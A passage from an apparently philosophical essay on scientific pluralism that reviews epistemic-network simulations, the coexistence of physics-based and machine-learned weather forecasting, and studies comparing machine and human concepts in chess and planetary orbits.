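In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. For *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor repeated the simulations with other values, running each setting at least 10,000 times. With ten agents who each treated 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage over the complete network was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent. The advantage was smaller when there were more agents and larger when agents treated fewer patients per round, since small samples are more often misleading.

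With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment, and the complete network found it in 99.12 per cent of runs. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, while the complete network took 20. That is a very long delay to avoid a rare mistake that results in one fewer cure per thousand patients.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse networks help only when the options are hard to tell apart and data are scarce. They find it odd to advise scientists who are short of data to share less of it. Stubborn scientists who keep testing an unpromising theory, or stricter standards of evidence, would also prevent hasty agreement without requiring anyone to ignore results. However, they think Zollman's more general point is robust, because some transient diversity was necessary in all the models they discuss.

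If diversity matters mainly for hard problems, its value can fall as evidence accumulates. Keeping phlogiston would then have been more useful before 1785 than in 1791, when, according to Blumenthal and Ladyman, the evidence was one-sided. Chang would dispute their reading of the evidence, but the simulations cannot settle this disagreement because the programmer must choose how hard the problem is.

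Experiments with people have given mixed results. Wu and O'Connor describe a 2016 experiment in which teams of six built up a technology in stages. When all six members saw every innovation, the team failed to reach the most advanced technologies. Partly separated teams reached them much more often, because small groups followed different paths and then combined what they had found. Combining findings in this way is closer to Chang's benefits of interaction than anything in Zollman's model, where agents have only two treatments and cannot combine them. In a 2012 experiment, however, groups with fewer links generally did worse at solving problems.

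### Other ways to avoid agreeing too soon

A community can preserve diversity without restricting communication. In some simulations, it helps if agents pay more attention to evidence that fits what they already believe, because they then give up their theories more slowly. Agents can also help by sometimes trying the option they think is worse. But the agent who does this risks a worse outcome, while everyone who hears the result benefits, so individual scientists may explore too little. Wu and O'Connor report a suggestion that funding bodies and prize committees could compensate for this.

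Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, which *Philosophy of Science* published in 2026, compared five influences on whether a community settles on a bad theory too early:

- how densely its members are linked
- how many members it has
- how strong their opinions are at the start
- whether their way of learning adapts
- whether weak ties connect them

They found that cutting links is only one way to make a community more accurate, and that greater accuracy often takes a lot of resources. Chang recommends keeping as many good systems as scientists have the resources to maintain, but he leaves open how many that is. Models can be used to measure the resources diversity requires, at least in simulated rounds and trials, but nobody knows how to convert these into research posts and laboratory time.

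Other modellers replace the two treatments with a landscape of possible methods, in which height stands for success. A community can get stuck on a low hill because every small step from there leads down. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) uses such a landscape to study AI tools that might narrow research. *Better than Best* (Wu 2023) found that agents can do better by copying any solution that improves on their own than by always copying the best one they can see. The less selective agents stay spread out for longer before they settle.

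### When success is misleading

Zollman's agents know whether a treatment has worked, but scientists often find it harder to tell how good a theory is, since they can test it only on the data they have. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) built this difficulty into 2,301 simulations. Each had between 20 and 200 agents, who carried out 2,500 experiments over 300 rounds. The simulated world had three to eight variables and consisted of patches of regular pattern surrounded by random noise.

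Each agent's theory was a small neural network, a program that adjusts its internal numbers until it fits the agent's data. Agents shared data and could copy parts of one another's theories. Louis and Dubova measured a theory's perceived success by how well it fitted the data its owner had collected. They measured its actual success by sampling the simulated world for fresh points that the agents never saw and checking how well the theory fitted them.

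The agents overestimated their theories even when they did not learn from one another, and they did so more when the world had more variables. Louis and Dubova call this overestimation an illusion of understanding. It was greater in communities with a strong success bias, where agents strongly preferred to copy the theories that looked most successful.

Success bias improved the worst theories but held back the best. The median error for the worst quarter of theories was 114 in strongly biased communities and 168 in unbiased ones. For the best quarter, it was 88 in strongly biased communities, even when they were good at recognising which theories worked, and 68 in unbiased ones. The bias had very little effect on the average. Agents who copied the same few theories made increasingly similar predictions and had fewer different ideas to build on. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends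 on the field. A hospital may care most about avoiding its worst treatments, while physicists looking for a new theory of gravity need only one that is very good.

Louis and Dubova also used an optimisation program to find the settings that made theories look most successful. Compared with random settings, its choices ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but only the 32nd for actual success. Imitation contributed to this gap, but so did the program's choice of the largest neural networks available. Large networks can memorise noise, so their theories fit old data well and new data badly.

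The paper recommends protecting minority approaches and, in some fields, developing parallel systems even if they are incommensurable. Its simulations support the first recommendation better than the second. Every theory is the same kind of network and predicts the same variables, so an agent can copy one piece of a rival's theory, align it with her own and use it immediately. Feyerabend argued, using the example of impetus, that some concepts cannot be transferred this way because they depend on laws that the other theory contradicts. Each agent also has only one theory at a time, and all agents in a community follow the same copying rules.

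### Agents with two theories of combustion

Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, let each agent hold two theories at once, one based on phlogiston and the other on oxygen. Both theories predict how much of something burns, how much gas is taken up and how the mass of the solid changes. Their average predictions for burning and gas start out the same, both 1. For mass, the phlogiston theory predicts a loss (−1) and the oxygen theory a gain (+1). Each theory also includes a quantity that nobody can observe, the phlogiston released or the oxygen absorbed.

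The paper acknowledges that this dispute is much simpler than the historical one. Cavendish and Kirwan, for example, could both explain why metals gain weight in calcination.

A pluralist agent, in the paper's sense, has two kinds of belief. Within each theory, she has estimates of the quantities and of how uncertain they are. She also has a degree of support for each theory, which she updates after every observation:

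new odds on oxygen = old odds × (probability the oxygen theory gave the observation / probability the phlogiston theory gave it)

Suppose the phlogiston theory made each of five observations 1.5 times as probable as the oxygen theory did. An agent who started at even odds would now favor phlogiston by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and would need five equally strong observations favoring oxygen to return to even odds.

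An agent with both kinds of belief can tell her neighbours what she expects to observe if a given theory is true, or how strongly she favours that theory. A monist agent has a single merged model of burning, gas and mass rather than rival theories, so she can share only her estimates.

In the first experiment, 16 pluralist agents observed everything and exchanged both kinds of message for 240 rounds. Solids lost mass for the first 80 rounds and gained it afterwards. Over 50 runs, the agents came to favour phlogiston, became uncertain some time after the change, and then switched to oxygen. Hallgren and colleagues compare the uncertain period to a scientific crisis. But with only two theories, an agent that moves gradually from one to the other must at some point find them about equally likely. The agents were also not wrong at first, since the phlogiston theory was correct about mass until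 the simulated world changed, whereas real chemists had to change their minds about a world that had stayed the same.

The second experiment kept the world fixed, with solids gaining mass throughout. Eight agents paid attention only to gas and eight only to mass, and each gave the other group's messages a total weight of 5 per cent. The programmers used the same 50 sets of observations in three conditions:

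- When pluralist agents shared only their predictions, the gas group favoured phlogiston and the mass group favoured oxygen.
- When they also shared which theory they favoured, both groups favoured oxygen.
- When monist agents shared their estimates, the groups' predictions still differed, but neither group had a preferred theory.

The two communities talk to each other and still seem to support different theories, as a pluralist might hope, but the most likely cause is a small difference in how the programmers connected the quantities. The gas group had little reason to favour phlogiston, since both theories predict the same average uptake of gas. In the oxygen theory, however, burning affects gas through the hidden oxygen, which adds some uncertainty. The published settings give gas a starting variance of about 0.86 in the oxygen theory and 0.82 in the phlogiston theory. The phlogiston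 theory's slightly sharper prediction would give it a little more support each round, which accumulates. The disagreement also ended once the gas group learned which theory the better-informed group favoured.

The third experiment tested which messages spread a change of theory. All 24 agents observed everything for 80 rounds, until the mass signal changed. After that, four still observed everything, while the other 20 treated their gas and mass readings as ten times noisier than before. The simulation ran for 600 rounds in all, with these results for the 20 poorly informed agents:

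| What agents shared after the change | Support for oxygen | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rose slowly and did not approach certainty | Lower than with shared predictions |
| Predictions only | Rose even more slowly | Slightly higher than with no sharing |
| Favoured theory only | Approached certainty | Lower than with both kinds of message |
| Both | Approached certainty soonest | Higher than with the favoured theory alone |

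Sharing predictions also made the four well-informed agents slightly less accurate. The other agents could not tell from a theory's predictions whether to adopt it, so they relied on the judgement of agents with better evidence. Most of the chemists Kusch describes also relied on reports from others, but they had reasons for trusting some people more than others. The simulated agents in this experiment give everyone the same weight, and would spread support for a wrong theory in the same way.

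In a further test with both kinds of message, the change spread fastest through a complete network and through a wheel with a well-informed agent at its centre. It spread more slowly when the well-informed agents formed a separate group with few outside links. On a ring, support for oxygen was still rising when the simulation ended. Dense networks did well partly because these agents receive observations whatever they believe, so they could not fall into Zollman's trap, in which agents stop learning about a treatment when they stop using it.

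For the same reason, the experiments do not show that a community gains anything by keeping a theory it no longer favours. Both theories stay available throughout, and no agent designs an experiment that only one of them would suggest. Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge this and propose letting agents choose their experiments as a next step. They still answer the question in their title with a tentative no, because monist agents cannot register or report a change of theory. That limitation follows from how they define monist agents, who appear only in the second experiment. A convergent realist could easily accept it, since an agent may compare two theories because she expects one of them to win.

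The agents also agree on which theory each message is about and what its quantities mean. An appendix states that the model does not cover incompatible vocabularies. Chemists in the 1780s had no such agreement about meanings, since even "add phlogiston" had no single translation into Lavoisier's terms. A simulated chemist can hold both theories without translating anything. To test incommensurability, a programmer would have to let two communities form their own categories from their own measurements before they exchanged any messages.

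## Physics-based and learned weather forecasts side by side, 2022–2026

Weather services now run two kinds of forecast for the same atmosphere, providing an example outside a simulation of two methods coexisting. One kind steps physical equations forward in time. The other uses a learned model, here a neural network fitted to decades of past weather. Both predict the same things, such as the temperature in Leipzig at noon on Thursday, and anyone can check that evening which came closer.

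### How each forecast works

Most physics-based and learned forecasts start from an analysis, an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes its analysis by combining an earlier short forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships and other sources. The earlier forecast fills the gaps between the observations.

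ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), covers the globe with a grid of points about 9 kilometres apart. At each point it applies equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air, works out the conditions a few minutes later, and repeats this until the forecast ends. One term in the equations describes the wind carrying warm or cold air along:

change in temperature = − wind speed × temperature gradient × time

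If the wind blows at 10 metres a second from a colder region, and the air is 1°C warmer for every 100 kilometres downwind, the temperature at a fixed point falls by 10 × 0.00001 × 3,600 = 0.36°C in an hour. Clouds smaller than a grid square need approximate rules, which scientists write themselves.

A learned model contains no such term. Researchers typically make one like this:

1. They collect pairs of past analyses, the second six hours later than the first.
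2. The network calculates the second analysis from the first.
3. A program measures the error, often as the average squared difference, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce it.
4. They repeat this over the whole archive many times.

To make a forecast, meteorologists give the network today's analysis and feed each result back in, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps. ECMWF calls its learned model the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). ECMWF says it trained the first operational version on ERA5 for 1979–2022, and then on its own daily analyses for 2016–2022. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a record of past weather that ECMWF produced by running old observations through one version of its physics-based system.

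### From experiments to daily use

In November 2022, researchers at Huawei released Pangu-Weather, one of the first learned models to rival the IFS. A month later, *GraphCast* (2022) described a Google DeepMind model that forecast ten days of weather in under a minute and beat the most accurate operational single forecasts on 90 per cent of 1,380 targets.

*AIFS* (2024), ECMWF's first paper on its own learned model, described an experimental system. On 25 February 2025 the centre began running the model every day alongside its physics-based IFS, and ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20 per cent over physics-based models on some measures. An ensemble version, which produces a set of slightly varied forecasts, followed in July. If 15 out of 50 forecasts in an ensemble show rain, the chance of rain is about 30 per cent.

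In December 2025 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced a single learned forecast called AIGFS, a learned ensemble, and a hybrid ensemble that includes physics-based forecasts. NOAA's researchers had built the learned models by retraining GraphCast on the agency's own analyses.

In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the IFS and the AIFS on the same day. The new AIFS also forecasts ocean waves, and Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its wave-height errors are about 10 per cent lower than those of the IFS. On 4 December Snell (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, announced experimental learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead. The IFS has also kept improving. ECMWF says its previous upgrade brought the largest gain in upper-air ensemble scores since 2011.

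### Accuracy and cost

The learned models now lead on most standard scores. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the AIFS beats the IFS for the vast majority of variables and forecast lengths, and *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) reports similar results for ensembles. But when *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared both ensembles with weather station measurements, the IFS was generally better for wind near the ground, perhaps partly because it has a finer grid. Statistical corrections to both forecasts removed much of the difference.

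NOAA (2025) found that AIGFS predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than its physics-based counterpart, especially several days ahead, but predicted their strength worse. A resident deciding whether to evacuate needs forecasts of both path and strength. According to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026), a new training method introduced in July improved the forecasts of strength.

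A 16-day AIGFS forecast needs 0.3 per cent of the computing resources of the physics-based one, so NOAA could run more than 300 of them with the same resources. ECMWF estimates that its learned model uses about a thousandth of the energy that its physics-based model does. These figures somewhat overstate the savings. According to TechSpot, NOAA's Daryl Kleist cautioned that they leave out the energy spent on training. They also leave out the resources used to produce the analysis from which the learned forecast starts.

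### Weather without precedent

One would expect a model fitted to past weather to forecast records badly, because its training data may include no example of, say, 41°C in a given place, whereas the equations in the IFS apply at 41°C as they do at 39°C. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues seemed to confirm this. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, and found that the learned models underestimated both how often records fell and by how much.

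Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison was unfair, because the two kinds of forecast were answers to different questions. Suppose the old record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 30 per cent chance of reaching 42°C and a 70 per cent chance of reaching only 36°C. A network fitted to minimise squared error should output the average:

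0.3 × 42 + 0.7 × 36 = 37.8°C

It will never forecast the record, even if its grasp of the chances is perfect. A single run of the physics-based model produces one possible day, either 42°C or 36°C, and looks brilliant whenever the record falls. Ensembles avoid the problem because they give probabilities. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles over land in 2022, including two learned ones, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2:

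| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every member | Improvement on the IFS in forecasting whether a record falls, three days ahead | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| IFS with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The uncorrected IFS missed far more records than the learned models did. Correcting it statistically, as many weather services do, removed most of the misses but produced too many false alarms. Even the three models that Zhang and colleagues had criticised contain more information about extremes than their raw output suggests. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated each forecast in the same way, and GraphCast and FuXi then outperformed the physics-based model in most settings.

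Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, looked at how far each record was broken. They measured the margin in units of s, the local variation in monthly extremes from year to year:

depth = (new value − old record) / s

If the old record is 40°C, the new one is 43°C and s is 2°C, the depth is 1.5. The advantage of the four tested learned ensembles over the IFS grew with depth for heat, but shrank for wind as records got deeper and forecasts got longer.

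They also found that switching the data used as the truth between ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis could by itself reverse the ranking of models. A physics-based system had helped to produce both datasets. A pluralist might see this as the old problem of finding a neutral standard, although weather stations offer a check that depends much less on either model. Wessel and colleagues got the same result when they used station data.

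Both ensemble studies cover a single year. A local record is also a fairly mild kind of novelty, because 41°C may be unheard of in London but ordinary in Baghdad, and the networks were trained on data from both places. The results are evidence against the claim that learned models fail whenever a record is broken, but they are weaker evidence about how the models would perform in a climate unlike anything in the archive.

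### Realism and explanation

Averaging also blurs the map. If a storm could pass 100 kilometres to either side of a city, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is a broad, weak storm that will never occur. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, are comparing physical, learned and hybrid models from 11 institutions for the World Meteorological Organization. They call the learned ten-day forecasts highly accurate but criticise their unphysical smoothing. They add that current learned models produce only some of the quantities that weather services need, so they "cannot directly replace" the physical ones.

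ECMWF's developers have had to choose between realism and scores in AIFS, their learned forecast model. The first version got the vertical winds wrong in the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks farther north and south. The second version corrected them, but Clare and colleagues report that this did not directly improve the scores. The new version also smooths less, which made some errors slightly larger. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) accepted the larger errors because they thought the forecast was more useful.

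That is good evidence for Chang's premise that people want several things from a science, but it does not show that those aims need separate systems, since ECMWF pursued both within one model.

Physics-based models keep a clearer advantage in explanation. To find out why a storm grew so fast, a meteorologist can rerun the model without the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and see whether the storm still grows. A learned model has no such term to remove. Researchers can still change its inputs and see how its output changes, and they are borrowing methods to do this. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) applies to a learned model tools that meteorologists developed to estimate the current state of the atmosphere.

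### Combined forecasts

NOAA's hybrid ensemble simply pools 31 physics-based forecasts with 31 learned ones. According to NOAA, it consistently beats both of its halves on most major measures. A little algebra shows why pooling can help. If two forecasts have errors with the same variance v and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

v(1 + ρ) / 2

With v = 4 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 3, so the average is better than either forecast. With ρ = 1 it stays at 4, because averaging two forecasts with identical errors doesn't reduce the error. The hybrid's success therefore suggests that the two kinds of model make partly different errors. The evidence would be stronger if the hybrid had been compared with a 62-member ensemble of one kind of model, since larger ensembles tend to do better anyway.

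A second method, spectral nudging, uses the two models at different scales. The learned model is good at predicting broad patterns, such as the position of a trough of low pressure over the Atlantic. At each stage, a program pulls the physics-based model's broad patterns towards the learned ones, while the physical equations determine the finer detail. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe this as the main way of building hybrids at present. The combined forecast has the learned model's skill several days ahead, along with a full set of physically consistent quantities and realistic local extremes.

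Researchers have also begun to put neural networks inside the physics-based system. *Batched NN 4D-Var* (2026) presents a hybrid framework for the IFS that uses one in 4D-Var, the procedure ECMWF follows to fit its analysis to observations.

These are clear cases of what Chang calls benefits of interaction. The hybrid ensemble is a better example than satellite navigation because its physics-based and learned models both forecast the weather, and NOAA gains from the differences between their forecasts.

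### An archive made with physics

The learned models depend heavily on physics-based forecasting. A physics-based system produced ERA5, and the analyses from which the AIFS starts each forecast also come from one. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes AIGFS as an "AI-based emulator" of NOAA's physical model.

"Emulator" is too weak a term for a learned weather model, because a mere copy of the physical model could not outperform it. Observations correct the analysis every few hours, so the archive holds a good estimate of what the atmosphere did, not what the physical model would have predicted ten days ahead. A network fitted to that archive can avoid some of the errors the physical model makes in stepping forward in time. It will still pick up errors that remain in the analysis, particularly where there are few observations.

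ECMWF saw how closely the AIFS is tied to the IFS when it prepared its May 2026 upgrade. The new IFS treated the ocean, sea ice and the snow on the ice differently, which altered its analyses. When developers started the old AIFS from these new analyses of the same weather, its errors in temperature two metres above the ground rose by up to 20 per cent. They then retrained the model on five months of trial analyses mixed with older ones. Chantry and colleagues found that the retrained model's Arctic temperature scores were about 30 per cent worse than before when each version was judged against its own analysis. Judged against observations, the AIFS ensemble still generally beat the IFS in the Arctic.

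ECMWF (2026) now expects that upgrading the IFS will very probably require upgrading the AIFS too. The dependence is mostly one-way, because the present AIFS needs the IFS for its starting point, while the IFS could run without the AIFS.

### Forecasts from observations alone

Several groups are trying to build learned forecasting models that don't depend on physics-based ones. These models have to work from raw measurements, which come from scattered places at irregular times and often capture temperature or moisture only indirectly, as radiation reaching a satellite.

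*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ObsCast, a regional system that uses no data from a physics-based model in either training or forecasting. One network turns satellite, radar and station measurements into a map of current conditions. A second network, trained on those maps, forecasts up to 18 hours ahead. The researchers checked the maps only where there are stations. At stations they had kept out of the training, the maps had temperature errors 5.9 per cent smaller, and wind errors 17.5 per cent smaller, than the US government's hourly analysis.

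ObsCast's forecasts for the mainland United States beat three physics-based models on most near-surface measures. After 14 hours, however, one US model predicted temperature slightly better at the stations. ObsCast also did badly along the northern border, where it has no continuous information about weather arriving from Canada. Its rain forecasts lost most of their advantage after four to eight hours. Zhao and colleagues say that global models trained only on observations still lag well behind operational ones.

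A similar limit appears in cloud forecasting. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) compares two learned models that forecast satellite images, one given only observations and the other also given winds and temperatures from ERA5. The second did better at every forecast length. It beat a physics-based model for about six hours and then fell behind. Google's *WeatherNext 3* (2026) takes a middle course by adding raw observations to a global learned model.

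The boldest attempt is ECMWF's prototype AI-DOP (direct observation prediction), which ECMWF describes in *From observations to forecasts* (3 November 2026). It trains without a reanalysis and starts its forecasts without an analysis. Every day it works through the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour steps, then runs forward on two grids, with points about 100 and 30 kilometres apart. It can deliver a forecast within minutes of the latest observations.

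If AI-DOP succeeds, it will be independent of the physics-based model but will still depend on human meteorology. It receives its data through the same system that prepares observations for the IFS. Some of these observations are interpretations, such as winds inferred by tracking clouds between satellite images. People also chose what the instruments measure and what the model has to predict. AI-DOP and the IFS are therefore still far from resembling two communities that form their own categories before they meet.

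### Coexistence or replacement?

Calling this case pluralism is an interpretation. ECMWF calls the two systems "complementary" and says that users "decide what best suits their needs". Frolov, Wang and colleagues, in *NOAA’s Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances*, likewise call NOAA's learned forecasts a complement to the physics-based ones. The agencies are describing a range of products, though their language resembles Chang's argument that different systems can serve different aims. Both kinds of model serve the aims of the people who run them.

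Schummer's doubt about Chang's chemists also applies here. The two kinds of forecast share observations, variables and scores, and are often produced in the same building, so they look more like two methods within one system of practice than like rival systems. They are also not obviously incommensurable, since both give a temperature in degrees for the same place and hour, so NOAA can pool them without translating anything.

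On the rival reading, the two methods coexist only while learned models replace physics-based ones, a period Zollman would call transient diversity. Learned models already score better on most measures with a tiny fraction of the computing power, and the reasons for keeping the older method are getting weaker. Critics said that learned models would miss record-breaking weather, but the better ensembles miss less of it than the IFS does. Learned models also lacked waves and snow cover, and ECMWF has since added both. If a global model trained on observations catches up, forecasting services will no longer need physics to produce the analysis that starts each forecast.

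The agencies are not yet acting as if that outcome were close, though it may come. In July 2025 ECMWF announced that the physics-based ensemble was "indispensable" for fine detail and for the links between air, ocean and ice (ECMWF, 2025). It has since begun work on ERA6, a successor to ERA5 that will cover more than 75 years and will again use a physics-based system. ECMWF expects the first part towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

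Weather services would also have a reason to keep both kinds of model even if the learned models had no gaps today. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues note that the physical models vary widely in design, while most of the learned ones at weather services use the same type of network. Many of the learned models also started from ERA5. If they share a weakness, a service that ran only learned models might not notice it until a forecast failed. The variety is already shrinking in one respect, since ECMWF stopped running outside groups' learned models in real time when it upgraded its own.

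This is Chang's argument for insurance again, and the insurance may come to seem not worth maintaining. A physics-based model could still be useful for explaining storms, or for simulating a climate that no archive contains, after it had stopped producing the daily forecast. A monist would not object to that, because the equations would still be the best account of how air moves and the network would be a faster way of calculating where it goes.

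## Experiments on what machine and human concepts share, 2022–2026

A machine-learning weather model gives temperatures in degrees because its developers chose that output, so researchers can learn little from its forecasts about whether the network sorts weather into the same categories as meteorologists do. To find out, they have to examine the numbers inside the network or give it an unfamiliar task.

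If human and machine science coexist as pluralists describe, their concepts should overlap only in part. Complete overlap would mean they had converged, and without any overlap people could use a machine's predictions but not understand them. Evidence for pluralism must therefore show both overlap and difference, and several experimenters have looked for it in chess, planetary orbits and videos of pendulums.

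### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) found strong correspondences between the program's internal representations and many human chess concepts. A convergent realist would expect this, since AlphaZero and humans had studied the same game.

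Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the differences. AlphaZero explores many possible lines of play from a position and chooses the best one. At each step, its network represents the position as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers compared a line AlphaZero chose with a worse line it had explored, and searched for another list, v, such that at every step

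v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Whatever v measures is at least as strong in the chosen line, so v may represent one of the reasons for the choice. The researchers kept v simple by making most of its numbers zero. They also used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because any concept that separated them was probably advanced.

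Most of the resulting lists were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
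- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each remaining v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

Because AlphaZero's network encoded both sets of games, the novelty filter can show that a pattern is rare in the positions grandmasters reach, but not that grandmasters don't understand it. They may understand an idea and seldom have a chance to use it.

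Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's play in the same puzzles without any names or explanations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
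| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2.

In one puzzle the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, so White could later sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness, but the grandmasters found such combinations new, and one called a related plan "not natural".

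Four grandmasters are a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues present the study only as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, though they think such experienced players are less likely to be influenced this way. A second group of grandmasters who had studied random AlphaZero moves would have been a better safeguard, but the researchers made that comparison only for the networks.

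*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that plays chess at grandmaster level. The researchers could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the early stages of the network's calculation with up to 85 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the later stages, which contribute more to the network's playing strength. The later stages may use other concepts, or they may encode the human ones in a form that is harder to detect.

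Pluralism fits the chess results best of the three answers, because people and machines shared some concepts, lacked others and could usefully exchange them. But the experiment was unlikely to find anything incommensurable, since the first filter discarded every concept that another network could not learn. Kuhn would distinguish learning from translating, and the grandmasters did learn from examples, much as he had learned Aristotle's terms without a dictionary. The researchers, however, could also describe the bishop manoeuvre in ordinary chess terms, so it could be translated at least roughly, though they warn that their descriptions may miss part of the concept.

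Chess also removes most disagreement about standards, because both sides accept the same rules and definition of winning. A convergent realist can say that the grandmasters were using a better theory of chess to correct their own.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force that explains them. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to predict each planet's next position. On systems it had not seen, its predictions scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

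Their test relies on the fact that many rules fit a few examples. Someone who continues the series 2, 4, 8 with 16 is assuming that the numbers double, while someone who continues it with 14 is assuming that the gaps grow by two. A network's guesses can reveal its assumptions in the same way. The researchers call their test an inductive bias probe, and it works like this:

1. They describe each planet's situation as Newton would, by the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
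2. They make up 100 small datasets. In each, they assign every situation a number calculated only from these quantities.
3. They give the trained network a little extra training on each dataset and record what it predicts for other orbits.
4. They check whether orbits in similar situations receive related predictions, and compare the results with those of a program that has the Newtonian quantities from the start.

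The network did badly. It often made similar predictions for very different situations and different predictions for very similar ones.

The researchers also trained the network to predict the force on a planet, and then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. Two of them appear here below Newton's law, where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance:

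Newton: F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Second sample: F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

Fourth sample: F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The second sample's formula leaves out distance, so under it the sun would pull equally hard on a planet at Mercury's distance and one at Neptune's. Two of the other formulas also leave out distance. When the researchers did the same with the program that had the Newtonian quantities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

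Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses shortcuts that work for one task and fail on others. A formula search also returns a formula even when the answers are mostly noise, so the five formulas may not describe anything the network uses. Either way, there is no rival theory here that could be incommensurable with Newton's, even though the network predicts very well and seems to lack the concept of gravitational force. Unlike the theories of impetus and phlogiston, which people could apply to new cases, these formulas do not carry over even from one sample to the next.

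A realist can fairly deny that the network's accuracy is the kind of success Laudan meant when he argued that success does not guarantee truth. Laudan counted a theory as successful only if it worked in a variety of cases, and the network failed when its task changed.

The same paper has a more promising example for pluralists. The researchers trained networks on records of games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board, and then had them reconstruct the board. The networks often put discs in the wrong places, but the reconstructed board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. Further tests showed that the networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. Classifying boards this way is useful for predicting the next move but not for counting discs. Dupré made a similar point about cooks and zoologists, who classify living things according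 to their different purposes.

### From Kepler's ellipses to Newton's force

Within a year, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to the way it received its data. The earlier team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide, and the network treated every bin as a separate word. It therefore began training with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, its map of space was so rough that a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly learn a force that depends on distance.

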